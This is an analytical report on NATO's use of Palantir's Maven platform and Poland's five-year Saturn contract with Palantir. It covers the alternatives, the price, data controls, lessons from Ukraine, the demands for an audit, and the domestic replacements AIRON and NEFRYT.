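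NATO's Maven platform can use language models from France's Mistral as well as from Meta, and companies from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom have linked their software to it. DIANA, NATO's programme for start-ups, chose ten more prototypes from 425 applications, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). These companies gain access to a large customer, but they may have to rebuild products written for Maven if NATO changes platform, which gives them a reason to want Palantir to stay.

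### Vandier's claim that there was no alternative

In May 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, said there was no viable alternative to Palantir's system. He had no national reason to favour an American supplier. His statement was hard to dispute at the time as a judgement on finished products, because the French army had tried Arcadia only in exercises and Helsing did not present Clarity until six months later.

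NATO's choice of Palantir is weaker evidence of what European companies could build, because NATO had not asked them to compete for the contract. For a newer purchase, of software to command air operations, the NCIA held a competition and gave contracts to the US companies Palantir and Anduril and to France's Athea, which had lost the competition to supply the DGSI. All three will install their products in NATO's systems for trials with realistic missions, and NATO will then choose one, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*. The trials will let NATO compare Athea's product with Palantir's on the same tasks.

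### Members without a contract of their own

A country can refuse to buy Maven and still have its forces depend on it. A German officer posted to SHAPE uses the headquarters' software. A brigade that Germany places under NATO command may receive orders that staff prepared in Maven, and its reports go back into the same system. NATO has also installed Maven at its joint command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, and plans to extend it to all the headquarters under Allied Command Operations. The German and Dutch governments can replace Palantir at home, but their new software will have to exchange data with Maven for as long as NATO uses it.

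Members can limit how the data they share is used. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gave AFCEA the example of a commercial satellite image that a country shares on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. NATO staff label the image, and the software then keeps it off the screens where other staff select targets. Previously, the condition might have been a line in an email that somebody could overlook.

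The method works only if the label is correct and every connected program enforces it. Information derived from the image also needs the restriction. If an analyst copies a bunker's coordinates into a separate report, the restriction is lost unless the report carries it too. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO officer, told the defence magazine Janes, adding that NATO had to be careful about how data go in and out.

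Fear of American access matters less for NATO's system than for a national one, because the United States is a NATO member and its officers can already see most of what a country releases to the whole alliance. Countries risk more if they connect a national database directly to NATO's system.

### Poland's contract

Poland signed its contract on 27 November 2026. Palantir says it has taken part in exercises and demonstrations with the Polish armed forces since 2023. On 23 December 2024 the two sides signed a public memorandum and a confidentiality agreement that the government did not announce. A letter of intent followed in October 2025, by which time Palantir had prepared a Polish version of Maven. The broadcaster RMF FM revealed the confidentiality agreement in October 2026, in RMF24's *Palantir i umowa o poufności z MON. Ujawniamy szczegóły porozumienia*.

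The contract runs for five years and costs about $300 million (1.23 billion zloty), according to TVN24's *Umowa MON z Palantirem podpisana*. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska armia podpisała kontrowersyjną umowę. Zapłaci miliard złotych* puts the cost at about 200 million zloty a year once the system is in place, or roughly 1 billion in total. The difference may come from rounding or the cost of installation.

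Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz compared the annual price to that of four Borsuk infantry fighting vehicles and said Poland had got much better terms than Britain. Poland is paying less per year, about $60 million compared with about £74 million for the British defence ministry's main order. But the two contracts may cover different services and numbers of users.

The Polish version is called Saturn, and every branch and major command is to get it, including the special forces and the territorial defence force. TVN24's *Sztuczna inteligencja w służbie polskiego wojska. Nowy kontrakt z Palantirem* describes how it should work when enemy forces start to move. Saturn helps estimate their number and direction and compares this with the positions of Polish units. It then suggests several responses based on the available weapons and troops, and the commander decides what to do.

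### The ministry's reasons

Kosiniak-Kamysz's main argument was that Ukraine could not have survived without Maven. General Wiesław Kukuła, the chief of the general staff, said the armed forces had recommended the system themselves and that artificial intelligence was their top priority. General Mariusz Chmielewski, who commands the cyber forces, wants to end the "islands" of data that different parts of the military collect and keep separate.

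The ministry also wanted software compatible with NATO's. The military checked compatibility before choosing, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system*, which cites the ministry's own news service. Polish troops would fight alongside allies under NATO commanders, and a shared platform should make it easier to exchange data with them. Members can also exchange data without a shared platform, since NATO says they are free to connect other systems.

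Kosiniak-Kamysz said he would have chosen a Polish supplier if one with comparable capabilities had existed. The obvious Polish candidate is DataWalk, a Wrocław company that presented its tools at a Europol event in 2024. It already has agreements with the ministry on data analysis for defence, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajna umowa MON z amerykańskim gigantem AI?*. DataWalk is known for finding links in records, which is closer to what Gotham does than to what Maven does, so the minister is probably right that it could not have supplied the whole system. He said the ministry had never tested more or searched harder for firms in Poland and Europe, but the ministry has not named the firms it considered or published a comparison.

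### How far the evidence from Ukraine carries over

Palantir has worked with the Ukrainian government since 2022. ABC Color's *Polonia y Palantir firman acuerdo para el uso de IA en ciberseguridad* (2025) lists geolocation, the collection of evidence of war crimes and mine clearance among the uses of its software. The use most relevant to Poland is air defence. Ukrainian forces use Maven and other Palantir products to combine data from thousands of scattered sensors and work out how to stop each incoming drone, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. The article credits the software with helping Ukraine plan strikes deep inside Russia and shoot down most Russian drones despite a shortage of air defence weapons.

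No European competitor can point to use on the scale of Palantir's in Ukraine. That use shows that soldiers can work with the software under fire and that they keep using it. How much it contributes to Ukraine's results is much harder to establish, because no public study separates its effect from that of Ukraine's drone crews, its allies' intelligence, the weapons it receives and its own battlefield system, Delta. Most of the strong claims come from Palantir, which sells the product, or from ministers who were explaining why they had bought it.

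It is not always clear which Palantir product Ukraine uses. When Kosiniak-Kamysz praised Ukraine's use of Palantir in October 2025, he named Gotham and Foundry. A year later he named Maven. In *Polska obronność potrzebuje najlepszego oprogramowania*, a Rzeczpospolita interview that Palantir paid for, the company's Louis Mosley says that Ukraine uses the same system as NATO.

Although Lubecke is enthusiastic about Maven, he compared the war in Ukraine to the First World War, when armies had new technologies but had not yet learned to make them work together. If he is right, even the most experienced users have not solved this problem, which Poland hopes Saturn will fix.

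Some of Ukraine's experience should transfer well. Poland would face the same Russian drones and vehicles, so image models that have learned to recognise them in Ukraine would be useful from the first day. Rzeczpospolita calls it an open secret that Ukrainians are contributing heavily to the software's development. But the Polish forces have different radars, aircraft and command procedures, which technicians will have to connect to the software one by one. In peacetime, each office can also refuse to release its data. Polish soldiers have trained in workshops and exercises, without the years of daily practice that Ukraine's soldiers have had.

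A spokesman for the cyber forces said the Polish workshops used only invented data and public sources. This was sensible for security, but it meant the workshops could not show how well the software handles Poland's real records, which have gaps, duplicates and old formats.

Reports from the war in Iran suggest what can go wrong. Maven reportedly helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets there within 24 hours. On the first day of the war, US forces bombed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 children. OKO.press' *Czy Palantir może szpiegować polskie wojsko?* (2026) summarises press accounts that Maven and Anthropic's Claude models played a part in the decision. According to these accounts, the system had classified the building as a military target from data more than ten years old, which nobody had checked. The Polish ministry promises that a person will make every decision,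 but that person would need to see how old the data are.

### What the Polish terms protect against

Kosiniak-Kamysz answered questions in parliament on 3 December, six days after the signing. He said only the armed forces will hold the servers and encryption keys, and that Palantir will have no access to the data and no remote access to the system. According to RMF24's *Kontrowersyjny system w wojsku. Szef MON rozwiewa wątpliwości ws. Palantira*, he also said that nobody can switch Saturn off from outside. The military will introduce Saturn in stages, and the system will receive each dataset only after the dataset's owner has formally agreed.

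If the military keeps to this, it removes most of the risk of a US data order. In Defence24's *Loud protest against Defence Ministry's deal with Palantir*, Maciej Łaska, who runs Palantir's Polish branch, argues that the CLOUD Act does not apply to such data because Palantir only supplies software. He says the company has never received a request under the act. His reading of the law is open to dispute, but Poland would not have to rely on it if Palantir had no access to the data. Łaska says the customer also controls the administrator accounts, which guards against access that holding the encryption keys alone would not prevent.

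Updates are harder to control, because a faulty one could corrupt data or stop the system even on a closed network. The army can test updates on a separate copy of the system first, but this takes time and skilled people.

A loss of support would affect an army at war sooner than a police force. For example, if Russia introduces a drone with a new shape, Saturn's image model may fail to detect it until somebody retrains the model on new pictures.

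How soon that happened without Palantir's help would depend on what Polish soldiers had learned to do themselves. In the letter of intent, Palantir agreed to provide full technical documentation, as well as staff to train Polish personnel and then introduce the system. The documentation and training reduce Poland's dependence on the company, but its staff will probably work closely with the military during the first phase, when soldiers know the software least. The minister's assurance about remote access does not cover what they may see on site.

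A Rzeczpospolita journalist asked Kosiniak-Kamysz whether Palantir could cut Poland off for political reasons, as had happened to Ukraine with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. He replied that Poland, unlike Ukraine, is an ally of the United States, and that cutting it off would call the whole alliance into question. His answer relies on American intentions, and the Anthropic order of June 2026 had applied to allies too. His later statement that nobody can switch Saturn off is more useful, provided the licence does not need regular renewal from Palantir.

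Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir* points out that outsiders cannot check any of these terms because the contract is unpublished. Accounts also differ on the price of a version separate from Palantir's cloud. An unnamed person who knew the negotiations told the investigative outlet Frontstory that the price had made the Polish side feel faint, but the minister says Poland paid nothing extra for the closed installation. Palantir may have dropped the extra charge, or the cost may be part of the $300 million.

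### The audit that critics wanted

Most of the Polish critics asked for an independent check before the signing. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital minister, wrote to the defence ministry in September to request an audit of the operational, legal and technological risks. An OKO.press article by the digital rights group Panoptykon says the audit was to cover who could access the data and how updates are made. In early November, Gawkowski's spokesman still had no information about what the defence ministry had done.

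According to Fakti.bg and Notizie.it's *Polonia, accordo con Palantir da 300 milioni per l'AI militare* (2026), the ombudsman asked in October about data protection, access to information and automated processing, and whether the cooperation was necessary and proportionate. He had received no answer by 5 November. Deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk has since told parliament that Saturn will not process citizens' data. This can hardly be true of soldiers, who are citizens too, because the system has to track their units and movements. But it would rule out a connection to tax or health records.

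On 8 November protesters marched to the presidential palace in Warsaw with slogans such as "Audit first, signature later". Their petition then had 3,852 signatures. Wojciech Klicki of Panoptykon compared the deal to Pegasus, Israeli spyware that Polish services had used against about 600 people. A parliamentary inquiry had concluded in October that the Polish state never fully controlled Pegasus, that data left the country, and that the services knew of this weakness and ignored it. The case explains why many Poles want more than a minister's assurance, but the technical comparison is weak because Pegasus's maker supervised part of its infrastructure, whereas the army is to run all of Saturn's.

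Kosiniak-Kamysz dismissed the campaign as lobbying. Karp said at the signing that Poland's enemies shout loudest against Palantir and spend heavily on propaganda to persuade "useful idiots". Neither remark addressed the request for an audit.

The minister says that military counter-intelligence examined the software with other NATO services, and that the state's legal office approved the contract. Poland's civilian Internal Security Agency told TVN24 before the signing that it had neither produced nor received any risk assessment of Palantir since December 2023, and that nobody had asked it for one. Both accounts can be true, because military counter-intelligence, whose findings are secret, is responsible for military systems.

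An inspection can reveal real faults. In September 2025 a US Army memo described "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls" in a command system that Anduril was developing with Palantir and Microsoft, according to Cybernews' *Palantir stocks have plunged, but Poland dives in and signs deal*. The system was a prototype and a different product from Maven. Because the army's own experts had inspected it, the army could deal with the problems, and says it has since done so.

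### AIRON and NEFRYT

Poland's cyber forces are developing two systems, AIRON and NEFRYT, that might one day replace Saturn. The ministry has said little about what they do and has published no timetable. Rzeczpospolita expects a Polish system to enter service before the Palantir contract ends in late 2031, and the minister has hinted at the same. In its report of the signing, TVN24 says only that AIRON and NEFRYT might offer Palantir's capabilities in future.

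A replacement would have to be ready before 2031 to leave time for the switch. France's domestic intelligence service expects to run Gotham and ArgonOS in parallel for one to three years while it moves to ArgonOS. If the Polish forces needed as long, AIRON or NEFRYT would have to be ready for use between late 2028 and late 2030.

The Polish military is developing Atlas, a new airspace management system that will rely partly on data processed by Saturn. A Polish replacement for Saturn would have to supply the same data in a form Atlas can read, without interrupting air defence. The ministry could preserve the option of replacing Saturn by documenting now which data Atlas takes from it and in what format, so that AIRON's and NEFRYT's developers can build to the same specification. Karp also hopes to sell Poland more products, according to TechRadar.
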